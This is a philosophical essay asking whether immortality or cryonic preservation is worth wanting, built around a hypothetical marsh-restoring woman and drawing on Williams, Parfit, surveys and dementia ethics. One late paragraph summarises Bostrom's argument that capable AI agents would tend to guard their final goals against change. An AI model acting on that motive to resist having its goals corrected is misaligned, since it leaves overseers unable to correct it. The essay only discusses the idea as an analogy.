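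If Joan at 30 can't connect the woman of 330 with anything she now cares about, she has little reason now to want that woman's life. But that doesn't give her a reason to prevent it, just as a stranger's different hobbies don't give her a reason to want the stranger dead. At 330, she will have 20 projects and expect to keep 16 of them for another decade, which is as good a reason to go on living as she had at 30. Only the prospect of becoming someone she abhors, as the young Russian feared, would give her a reason at 30 to prevent that later life.

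So a change of character can explain why someone might not care about living for ever, but not why we should think ourselves "lucky in having the chance to die", as Williams put it. To explain that, he needs his claim that someone whose character stays the same will run out of things to do.

### Running out of things to do

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer questions this by distinguishing two kinds of pleasure. Some pleasures exhaust themselves, such as climbing Everest or working out a mathematical proof, and few people want them twice. Others can be repeated if people leave enough time between them. People will come to hate a favourite song if they play it all day, but may still enjoy it after 40 years if they play it once a month. Joan has watched redshanks return to the marsh every spring and is not tired of them. According to Larry Temkin, whom Gorman cites, Parfit said that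 he never tired of hearing *The Marriage of Figaro* or *Tristan und Isolde*.

Pereira and Timmerman consider the possible reply that after enough repetitions, another adds nothing. Shelly Kagan imagines someone who has visited every great museum in the galaxy and seen billions of works of art. The next picture is one she has never seen, but it offers her nothing fresh. Pereira and Timmerman doubt that any principle could determine how fast value declines, and it seems absurd that after a certain number of close friends, another would add nothing to a person's life.

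Tanyi and Karlander observe that a person of any character can feel pleasure, so the prospect of repeatable pleasures needn't connect a distant life with Joan's present aims. She may also want to hear *Figaro* next month only on the assumption that she will be alive then. A life full of such conditional desires could be pleasant without giving her any reason to prolong it.

Gorman offers the strongest defence of Williams on boredom. A person can be bored with one thing or with everything, and the boredom can pass or be permanent. A mathematician who has had enough after seven hours will be keen again tomorrow. Elina faces permanent boredom with everything, and it is permanent because she is right that nothing is left that could interest her. This distinction answers Fischer's complaint that Williams holds endless lives to a higher standard than ordinary ones, which people find worthwhile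 despite some dull afternoons. Williams applies the same standard to both, but an endless life is long enough for permanent boredom to set in.

The obvious objection is that the world contains far more than anyone could exhaust. Gorman replies that a person must also be able to take an interest in what is available, which depends on who she is and what she has already done. She also can't create an interest just because she needs one. A passenger flying to London takes an "interest" in finding her seat only because she wants to get there. Similarly, if Joan took up tennis purely to have a reason to live, tennis would give her no reason of its own to live.

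That much seems right, but it doesn't follow that a person's interests must narrow. Joan's love of birds led her to tides, then to floods, and then to village politics. The Berkeley students rated nearly every kind of goal lower at 40 than at 18, but that may have been because they were concentrating on fewer goals, not running out of them. Gorman reads Williams as treating the limit as a fact about human psychology, and concedes that it may not hold for everyone.

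Some projects have no natural end. Neil Levy suggests the pursuit of truth or justice, and Jeremy Wisnewski imagines a musician who masters every instrument and then invents new ones. Gorman doubts that the musician's project would last for ever, because the new instruments would have to be different in interesting ways. Learning a trumpet with a slightly longer bell isn't much of a challenge to someone who already plays one. Gorman thinks other projects are better candidates. A painter can want to paint her best picture yet, succeed, and want the same again. Someone who aims to do one good deed a day will never run out of people who need help, and those people will need different things.

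Tanyi and Karlander think curiosity could make an endless life worth wanting, but only the curiosity of a person who wants to see what will happen and can follow events without trying to control them. Someone who greedily collects knowledge might end up with no other side to her character, or change with each new subject until she had no settled character. Joan might want to know what the coast will look like in 500 years. She could never complete a project of this kind, because there will always be something that hasn't happened yet. However, Elina saw 300 years of history and it didn't help her. Curiosity can keep someone going only if she also cares how things turn out.

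Other critics accept that endless life would be boring but question whether that would be so bad. Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa, whom Tanyi and Karlander discuss, distinguish boredom with particular repeated experiences from boredom with life in general. They cite psychological research to show that withdrawal and anxiety accompany general boredom, and argue that repetition need not cause it. Tanyi and Karlander reply that Williams's real concern is that an immortal's existence would be impoverished, and that boredom is only a sign of this. Research on how different kinds of boredom feel can't settle whether a life with nothing left to achieve still has meaning.

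Thaddeus Metz goes further and denies that boredom makes a life meaningless. If Mother Teresa had been bored every minute she spent with the sick, her life would still have mattered because she helped them. Joan could also be bored with mending the sea wall and still have a reason to stay alive because it protects the village. But on Williams's theory, even a great cause gives no reason to someone who has stopped caring about it, so Joan has this reason only while she cares about the village. And if somebody else can mend the wall just as well, even her concern for the village gives her little reason to live.

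### Forgetting what one has done

Christopher Belshaw points out that his boredom at seeing *Hamlet* for the twentieth time depends on remembering the other nineteen. People forget a great deal in 80 years and would forget much more in 800. Joan might restore 40 marshes, remember only the last three, and start on the next one with enthusiasm.

Roy Perrett finds this prospect nauseating. He thinks that in an endless life of forgetting, a person either never reaches her goal or has already reached it infinitely many times. Gorman adds that people may remember exactly the things that once interested them most. Even if they don't, a thoughtful immortal would realise that she had probably done all this before, and might find it futile.

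How futile it would be depends on what Joan wants. If she wants to be the first person to bring the tide back to a drained coast, finding out that she did it 600 years ago would spoil the achievement. If she wants these particular fields to fill with redshanks, her earlier marshes don't matter, because they were in other places and had different birds.

Forgetting might cure Joan's boredom without moving her to the other side of Williams's dilemma, even if it cuts her off from her past, because a person can lose memories and keep her character. D.B. lost every memory of his past but still knew his own character. So a person might keep the concerns that make her who she is, and forget enough of what she has done about them to find it fresh. This is perhaps the best reply to the claim that a constant character must end in boredom. Few would want D.B.'s amnesia, but the ordinary forgetting that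 Belshaw has in mind is much milder.

### What the world takes away

Suppose Joan lives to 180 and the marsh is fully restored. If she only wanted to restore it, the marsh would give her no further reason to live. Mitchell-Yellin, in *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality*, thinks this is a defect in Williams's picture, and that we should look at what people value as well as what they want. Someone who wants a watch stops wanting it once she has it. If she values it, she still thinks it is good, minds when it gets scratched and wants to look after it. A restored marsh needs looking after too, and Joan's desire to protect it could last as long as the marsh does.

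On this view, an immortal should worry about losing the things she values. People can want something that doesn't exist yet, but Mitchell-Yellin argues that it makes no sense to go on valuing a watch after someone has melted it down, or a relationship after the other person has died. Many widows would dispute that, but they would agree that nobody can look after a marriage when one partner is dead. If Joan alone had the elixir, she would lose her husband, her friend, the neighbour's daughter and eventually the village. She might also lose the marsh to the sea.

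Joan could still enjoy an endless life, because she could come to value new people and places. But even if her character never changed, the two permanent projects in the calculation would last only as long as the marsh and the friend. If Joan's friends also had the elixir, many of her relationships could continue, but the sea could still destroy the marsh.

Mitchell-Yellin considers whether people would eventually lose the ability to care about things that remained. His examples of lasting care include a woman who holds her dying husband's hand after more than 60 years of marriage. These examples come from lives of ordinary length, so they only weakly support claims about thousands of years.

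### A longer life and a life that cannot end

Elina could always refuse the elixir and die, and she did so after becoming bored at some point in her first 342 years. Scheffler has pointed out that the problem of exhaustion therefore concerns the length of a life, not its endlessness. If a person's character can sustain only 300 years of interest, even a life that ends after 400 years is too long. If it can sustain 30,000, Williams's argument gives that person no reason to refuse the first 29,000. Endlessness guarantees only that a person will reach the limit, if there is one, and Elina's story is no evidence of where it lies for anyone else. So Joan can accept everything Williams says and still want her extra 110 years.

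Other arguments do concern endlessness. Scheffler thinks love, work, courage and humour matter to us as they do because our lives are limited. Someone with unlimited time would hardly ever face a tragic choice, since she could do one thing now and the other later. Altshuler makes the weaker claim that immortals might have projects, but we can't imagine them, because ours get much of their meaning from their place in a life with a shape. If people suddenly became able to fly, they might walk about for a few days out of habit, but they would soon live differently. He expects that someone who became immortal would likewise carry on with her old projects for a time, then drift into a life we can't picture.

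Altshuler concludes that always wanting to live longer is different from wanting to live forever. Joan could want another decade at the end of each one, for reasons she fully understands, without ever wanting eternity. He also cites Mikel Burley's view that we can't judge whether a life is desirable without some idea of it as a whole, and an endless life has no whole to consider.

How strange an endless life would be also depends on whether the person could still die. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) deny that immortality would necessarily be boring, and they insist on distinguishing kinds of immortality. A medically immortal person doesn't age or fall ill but could still die in an accident, whereas a truly immortal person can't die at all.

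Aaron Smuts worries that without a deadline people would never get round to anything. But medically immortal people could still die, so they couldn't count on having another chance. Even truly immortal people would face deadlines in their work. If Joan doesn't mend the wall before the winter storms, she will lose the creeks, and her friend won't live for ever even if she does. But such deadlines mostly exist because things can perish, so someone whose whole world was as safe as she was would have few of them.

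A life without end might also make each project matter less. Pereira and Timmerman attribute this worry to David Beglin, who wrote *Should I Choose to Never Die?* (2017). At 70, Joan has spent more than half her life, 40 years, on the marsh. If she lived 10,000 years, the whole 150-year restoration would take up 1.5% of her life. Beglin doesn't claim to know that people would then care less about their work. They might find another way of deciding what is important, but nobody knows whether they would.

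### Should Joan take the elixir?

Gorman thinks that some people could enjoy an endless life, but that nobody has good reason to believe they are one of them. Joan would need a project that stayed interesting for ever, or the ability to return happily to things she had exhausted and forgotten. She could find out whether she had either only by living far longer than people do.

Gorman presents the choice as a bet. If Joan refuses the elixir, she gets an ordinary life with a value of 100. If she takes it, she gets infinite value if she stays interested, and infinite disvalue if she ends up permanently bored. The middle row below, added here with invented numbers, covers an elixir that she can stop taking. In this case, she enjoys 400 years, is bored for 20 and then stops. Each good year counts as 1 and each bored year as −1.

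| | She would end up permanently bored | She would stay interested for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Takes an elixir she can't stop | −∞ | +∞ |
| Takes an elixir she can stop | 380 | +∞ |
| Refuses | 100 | 100 |

If there is no way to stop living, the expected value of taking the elixir is undefined, because plus infinity and minus infinity can't be added. Gorman concludes that we should be very cautious about choosing immortality. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing is just as risky, because it may mean missing an infinite good, and that accepting at least seems permissible. Expected value can't settle the disagreement, because an undefined value is neither more nor less than 100.

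With a way to stop, taking the elixir is better in both columns. This fits Tanyi and Karlander's distinction between choosing immortality once and for all and choosing, at regular intervals, to live a while longer. If Joan chose once, she would have to choose for eternity with the character she has now. If she chose at intervals, she could use the concerns she had each time. Tanyi and Karlander doubt that this would keep her going for ever, because Williams held that people cannot bring themselves to do some things, which limits how far anyone's character can change. But if she reached that limit, she could stop.

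The row may make ending an endless life look too easy. Someone can be bored with everything and still be afraid to die, just as the monks denied the self but were terrified of losing it. A person could also put off the decision for centuries because no single day seems bad enough. The numbers don't include the burden of choosing when to die, which most people never face.

Elina's elixir worked for 300 years at a time, and at 342 she refused the next dose. If the earlier centuries were mostly good, she was also right to take the first dose.

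## What would preservation have to preserve to be worth wanting?

Nobody sells Elina's elixir, but Joan could pay a company to store her body in liquid nitrogen when she dies, in the hope that someone will revive her. People usually describe this as a way of saving the self. ChinaTechNews' *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) points out that we forget most of what happens to us and are still ourselves at 30, 50 or 70, and describes technologists who want to preserve that continuity beyond death. But a revived Joan could have no interest in the marsh, and the marsh could do well even if the company failed to revive her.

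So there are four possible outcomes:

| | The marsh project lasts | The marsh project doesn't last |
|---|---|---|
| **Joan lasts** | She wakes up in a century and goes back to work | She wakes up and no longer cares about the marsh, or finds it under the sea |
| **Joan doesn't last** | A copy of her, the neighbour's daughter or a trust finishes the marsh | The company goes bankrupt and the trust sells the land |

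Here, "Joan lasts" means that the subject lasts, so if somebody drops a spade on Joan's foot, she will be the one who feels it.

### What the methods keep

Technicians use two main preservation methods. In cryopreservation, they fill the body with chemicals that prevent ice from forming and cool it to −196 °C. In fixation, they use aldehydes, which lock proteins in place so that they can't decay. They can also combine the two. Nobody has yet revived a person preserved by either method.

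Both methods keep the brain's structure but stop its activity. *Structural brain preservation* gives evidence that the structure is enough for long-term memory and personality. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient wakes up with memories and personality largely unharmed. Short-term memory probably depends on continuing activity, so a revived Joan might not remember her last few minutes.

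*Extending biostasis to pregnancy* reports that nematodes still showed learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them. But a nematode has about 300 neurons and a human about 86 billion, and no independent team has repeated the experiment.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists whether such methods could work in principle. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons. The researchers then asked how likely it was that someone could, in theory, decode at least some of an animal's long-term memories from its brain after a technically perfect preservation. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 75% and 10%.

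Only about one in 13 people contacted took part, and Kendziorra works for a foundation devoted to preservation. The same team later surveyed 334 American physicians (*Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026). The physicians imagined a patient whose brain was intact down to the synapses, and gave a median probability of 25.5% that it still held much of the information behind memory and personality. Both figures assume that the preservation went very well. In practice, the brain may go without blood for some time before preservation can start.

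### Joan and the marsh both last

People on every side of this debate can approve of Joan waking up as herself and returning to the marsh, but they disagree about which parts of her have to survive for that to happen.

The neuroscientists answered questions about memory. Max More (2014), in *The Diachronic Self*, thinks philosophers have overrated memory too. More wrote it as his doctoral dissertation in 1995 and posted it online after becoming head of Alcor, an American cryonics organisation. He accepts Parfit's theory of identity but thinks Parfit said too little about which psychological links count most. He also replaces the usual definitions of death, based on the heart or consciousness, with one based on information, which would presumably allow that a well-preserved patient is not yet dead.

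More considers eight kinds of link: memories, intentions, dispositions, beliefs, abilities, desires, values and projects. He treats memories and everyday beliefs as the least important, and values and projects as the most important. Suppose a timid man with no interest in politics woke up with Winston Churchill's memories. He could remember giving the wartime speeches, but he would react to them as a timid man would, and Churchill's family would get little comfort from him. If a man instead lost every memory of particular events but kept his values, projects and temperament, people would recognise him far more easily than if he kept only the memories. Strohminger and Nichols questioned relatives of dementia patients, who seem to have judged in much the same way.

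More distinguishes values from other desires by adapting an idea from the philosopher Stephen White. In the thought experiment, a pill lets people remove, add, strengthen or weaken their own desires, guided only by their other desires. A man's craving for alcohol may be his strongest desire, but he would remove it because it conflicts with his wish to be healthy, keep his job and stay married. His values are, roughly, the desires that would survive because many others support them. A project is a cluster of such desires together with beliefs about how to satisfy them. Projects can also create new values, as when someone learns to put up with discomfort for the sake of the work and comes to admire toughness for its own sake.

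Counting links can therefore make people look more changed than they are. In one of More's examples, a man leaves his job as a CIA computer analyst to lobby for changes in schools. His daily work is completely different, but he took both jobs because he fears that American society is becoming corrupt.

The link also has to work in the right way. In another example, a woman gives up her plan to read all of Aristotle, and a fanatic who hears about this locks her up and forces her to read every word. Her old intention helped to cause the reading, but she reads to stay alive, so More denies that this is a real psychological connection. Suppose Joan signs a contract before she dies, promising to work on the marsh after her revival, but wakes up indifferent to the marsh and works there only to avoid being sued. She does what the younger Joan intended, but the project hasn't lasted in her.

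If More is right, the surveys left out the most important question, which is whether a preserved brain would still hold what the person cares about. The physicians' question about personality comes closest. Joan could recover from a good deal of memory loss by reading in her notebooks where the creeks are, but the notebooks couldn't make her care about the creeks.

More's ranking is his own judgement, and it works better for a person's character than for the subject who has the experiences. *The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* (2001), a dissertation written against Parfit, argues that people get what matters in survival only if their consciousness continues or returns. On that view, preservation could succeed even if it erased everything on More's list, as long as Joan was the one who woke up.

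### Why people want it or refuse it

Even a perfectly preserved Joan could wake up to find her husband and friends dead. Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra (2021) questioned nearly 1,500 Americans for *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation*, and the most common worry, shared by 45%, was that their loved ones would be absent when they woke up. Fewer worried that the procedure probably wouldn't work (32%) or that they wouldn't understand the society they woke up in (29%). Cost also put many people off.

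| What people said about living longer | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| They wish to see what the future will be like | 45% | 30.5% |
| They would like another 100 youthful years | 44% | 23.7% |
| They would live indefinitely if they could | 26% | 25.7% |
| Death frightens them | 18% | 19.7% |
| They are interested in preservation | 20% | 20.1%, including any already signed up |

The Swiss figures come from 249 adults whom Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues (2026) surveyed for *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*. In Switzerland, people who feared death were slightly more open to preservation, but in the United States they were not. Far fewer people act on an interest in preservation than express one. In the American survey, 6% said they had decided on preservation, and four-fifths of those had done nothing to arrange it.

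The American respondents had answered an online advertisement that mentioned brain freezing. People who work for organisations that promote or sell preservation helped write both surveys. Neither team reports asking whether people had something to finish. The wish to see the future is the nearest thing to a project in the answers, and nobody else can satisfy it for the person who has it. The worry about loved ones is also about projects, because a marriage can't continue if only one partner wakes up.

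### Joan lasts but her projects don't

Suppose the company revives Joan with some damage to her brain. She is cheerful, enjoys her meals and likes looking at birds, but she has no aims and no idea that the marsh was ever hers.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a similar case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student, Andrew Firlik, had written about his visits to a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease, whom he called Margo. She sat with mystery novels, though her place in the book jumped from day to day. She also enjoyed painting and music, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin imagined that Margo, while still well, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now caught pneumonia, should her doctors let her die?

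Dworkin thought they should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern whether one's life is going well as a whole. Margo can no longer form critical interests, but he thought she still had the ones she had formed earlier, because it is still her life. He therefore thought that what a person wanted her life to be about should count in deciding how it ends, even if she no longer remembers what that was.

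Rebecca Dresser, an American scholar of law and medical ethics, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that many people take life a day at a time and have no firm view of it as a whole. Those who do have one may know little about dementia when they sign an advance directive, and Margo can't revise her decision now that she knows what it is like. Dresser also raised the possibility, familiar from Parfit, that so few psychological links remain that the directive comes from a different person. Above all, she thought doctors and the law should attend to the contented woman as she is now.

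In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska questioned an assumption behind Dworkin's argument. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, not merely want them. Someone who values a thing thinks it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, and may measure her own worth by it. She can do this without remembering her past or seeing her life as a whole. One of Jaworska's examples is Dr B., a patient who was proud to help a researcher study his illness and dismissed the games at his day centre as filler. He could hardly have run the study, but he could care about it, and he needed other people's help to act on that.

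Whether this protects Margo depends on whether she valued her books and painting or merely liked them, which is hard to tell from Firlik's description. But this view does lower the standard for having a project. If the revived Joan gets upset when people trample the nests, and thinks they ought to know better, she has begun to care about something again.

Williams's two conditions for an endless life help show how much Joan should want such a life beforehand, because the revived woman could well be Joan and still have nothing to do with Joan's present aims. But in "The Self and the Future", an essay in *Problems of the Self*, he argued that a man who expects torture tomorrow would still fear it if he learned that he would lose all his memories first. By that reasoning, Joan has a strong reason to want the company to treat the revived woman kindly, but not much reason to want there to be one.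 If Joan wants pleasant days from the future, though, the revival would give her those.

Like Margo, Joan could leave instructions. Hers would forbid anyone to revive her unless she would still care about the things she cares about now. Such a clause might be popular, since 44% of respondents in the American survey said they would be much more likely to sign up if they could set the conditions of their revival. It is also easier to defend than Margo's document. While Joan is in storage, there is no contented woman whose present interests conflict with the instructions, so Dresser's main objection doesn't apply. But if the company revived Joan by mistake, the objection would apply in full, and it would be monstrous to kill a cheerful woman because she didn't meet a condition in her instructions.

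### The projects last but Joan doesn't

Instead of repairing Joan's body, a future company might scan her preserved brain, destroying it in the process, and build an emulation, a computer system that reproduces the causal processes inside a brain as well as the behaviour they produce. The neuroscientists' median estimate was a 40% chance that someone could in theory build one from a preserved brain, or 62% if its activity had been recorded beforehand. Their median date for the first human emulation was around 2125. If Joan turned 70 this year, the marsh would be due to become whole about 11 years after that date.

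According to *Biostasis*, some people think an emulation would feel something as long as it reproduced what the relevant parts of the brain compute. Others think its parts would have to act on one another physically as they do in a brain, which might require special hardware.

Suppose the emulation does feel things, and is delighted when it sees the finished marsh through a camera. Has Joan paid to see the marsh, or for somebody else to see it? The emulation can't tell, because it would feel that the plan had worked in either case. Parfit would call the question empty, because Joan already knows how the emulation relates to her. According to More, identity can also survive an abnormal or indirect cause, as long as there is some causal connection.

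The philosopher Michael Hauskeller disagrees. In *My Brain, My Mind, and I* (2012), he argued that we have little reason to think an exact functional copy of a brain would have experiences like the original's, or any at all. He thought we have even less reason to think a similar mind would be the same self. The defender of consciousness against Parfit would also want to know whether Joan's own consciousness had returned, and wouldn't accept that the question is empty.

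Korsgaard's series-person, whose body changes every year, suggests another answer, that preservation would have to continue a person's life as an agent. One emulation that took over Joan's promises and friendships might do this, but three emulations, each restoring a different marsh, would be leading three lives.

Joan doesn't have to settle this before deciding what an emulation is worth to her. If she wants the marsh to recover, the emulation is a successor with an unusually good memory, whether or not she survives in it. But if she wants to stand on the marsh herself, its value to her depends entirely on whether she survives. Someone who can't decide between Parfit and Hauskeller could reasonably pay what a good successor is worth, plus a little more for the chance of being there.

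An emulation would be at a disadvantage as Joan's successor because it would share her mistakes as well as her knowledge, whereas the neighbour's daughter can argue with her. A trust can last for centuries and replace its staff, but it can drift from its purpose, as Joan nearly did when she began to chase the carbon figures.

Nick Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), a paper about what very capable artificial agents would tend to want, gives a reason why goals might matter more than the self. An agent with a final goal will usually try to keep it, since a later version with another goal would stop pursuing the present one. Bostrom thinks this motive is in a sense more fundamental than the motive to survive. People may doubt this, he says, because survival is usually one of the things they want for its own sake. Software agents could easily change bodies and make exact duplicates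 of themselves, so keeping one particular body or running copy need not matter much to them. He suggests that it might make more sense to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their memories or personalities, and that continuity of goals could be a key part of their survival. This is close to claim (c), that the continuation of a person's projects is what matters in survival. But if one of Joan's final goals is to walk on the marsh herself, an exact duplicate may not achieve it.

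Preserving Joan would also be a project that other people had to continue without her. They would have to top up the liquid nitrogen for decades, and later people would have to want to wake her. When Gillett and colleagues asked the Americans about the most significant risks to revival, 48% chose the company going out of business and only 25% chose the crudeness of current methods.

### Neither lasts

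Joan could also end up with nothing, and paying for preservation might make that more likely. Rodrigues dos Santos and colleagues put the typical price at $180,000 to $220,000. Suppose Joan has $200,000 and can either pay for preservation or fund a trust.

Suppose that an emulation would be Joan, and that the neuroscientists' 40% is the chance that one is possible in theory. The other figures are invented. There is a 50% chance that her own preservation goes as well as the ideal, a 50% chance that the company survives, and a 30% chance that somebody develops the technology and uses it on her. Multiplying all four gives her a 3% chance of waking up. The marsh still has an 85% chance of recovering with the trust and a 40% chance without it.

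| | Joan pays for preservation | Joan funds the trust |
|---|---|---|
| Joan wakes up and the marsh is whole | 1.2% | 0% |
| Joan wakes up and the marsh has failed | 1.8% | 0% |
| The marsh recovers without Joan | 38.8% | 85% |
| Neither | 58.2% | 15% |

Preservation raises her chance of waking up by three percentage points and lowers the marsh's chance of recovery by 45. It is worth choosing only if she values waking up at least 15 times as much as the marsh's recovery. A richer woman could pay for both, and a woman with no interest in marshes might think a 3% chance of waking up worth having.

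Parfit found some comfort in the links that remain after a death, but More denies that giving up belief in a lasting self should make death seem less bad. People once thought that living things contained a vital force. When biologists explained life without one, nobody concluded that living things had never really been alive. In the same way, he thinks, someone who learns that a person consists of psychological links still has a life to lose, because what she cared about all along was her interests, values and goals.

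This seems right about Joan, who would lose the marsh as well as herself. It is less clear for someone whose work is finished and whose friends are dead. In the American survey, 29% said death is natural and should not be avoided, and some of them may have felt they would leave little unfinished.

### Until when?

Suppose preservation works reliably, either by keeping Joan healthy and awake or by pausing her and waking her later. She has to write down how long it should last. She could have it end on a set date, end when the marsh is complete, or continue without limit.

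Waking in 110 years would let her see the marsh whole, if silt builds up at the expected rate. She also has a fair idea of what she is asking for. More accepts that someone with a very long life ahead may be unable to care about it as a whole, and suggests caring about the longest stretch that people can now picture. But if she sleeps the whole time, she will see the result without having done the work. Waking for one spring in every ten years would at least give her 11 springs on the marsh.

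Preserving Joan until the work is done could be the worst of the three options, though it sounds closest to what she wants. Nobody can say exactly when a marsh is finished. If the sea rises faster than the silt builds up, it never will be, and Joan will have agreed to an endless life without meaning to. If others finish it in 60 years, her life will end just as she gets to enjoy the marsh, while she still values it and wants to look after it. She would also have a strong reason not to dig the last creek, because finishing the marsh would end her life.

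Preservation without limit raises the doubts that Hauskeller expressed in *Forever Young?* (2011). Supporters of radical life extension hope to stop the body from ageing, but he argued that the mind would go on ageing even in a young body. On this view, people also grow old by living through things, and a medicine that repairs joints and arteries won't undo that. He may underestimate how much people forget, and in Joan's case forgetting might keep the work fresh.

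More takes a far more hopeful view. He argues that people may reasonably care about a later self more than the surviving links alone would justify, because they may value their lives as a whole, want to change, or expect to come closer to the person they would like to be. Imagine two futures in which Joan keeps 40% of her present attributes. In one, she is no longer bad-tempered or vain, and has gained abilities she always wanted. In the other, she has lost her good nature and most of her skills. The same number of links survive in both, but she has much more reason to look forward to the first. Ideally, More would keep nearly everything he now likes about himself and add so much that it became a small part of who he was.

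That helps more with the next few decades than with the next few thousand years. Joan can say what would count as an improvement by her present standards, but those standards will change too, and the people who answered Quoidbach's questions underestimated how much theirs would. If she signs up without limit, she has to trust someone she can't yet imagine.

Her best choice is probably a date she can renew each time she reaches it. At 180 she might find the marsh whole and want another ten years to look after it, or to start on the one down the coast. She should be awake when she decides, and for long enough beforehand to find out whether she still cares.
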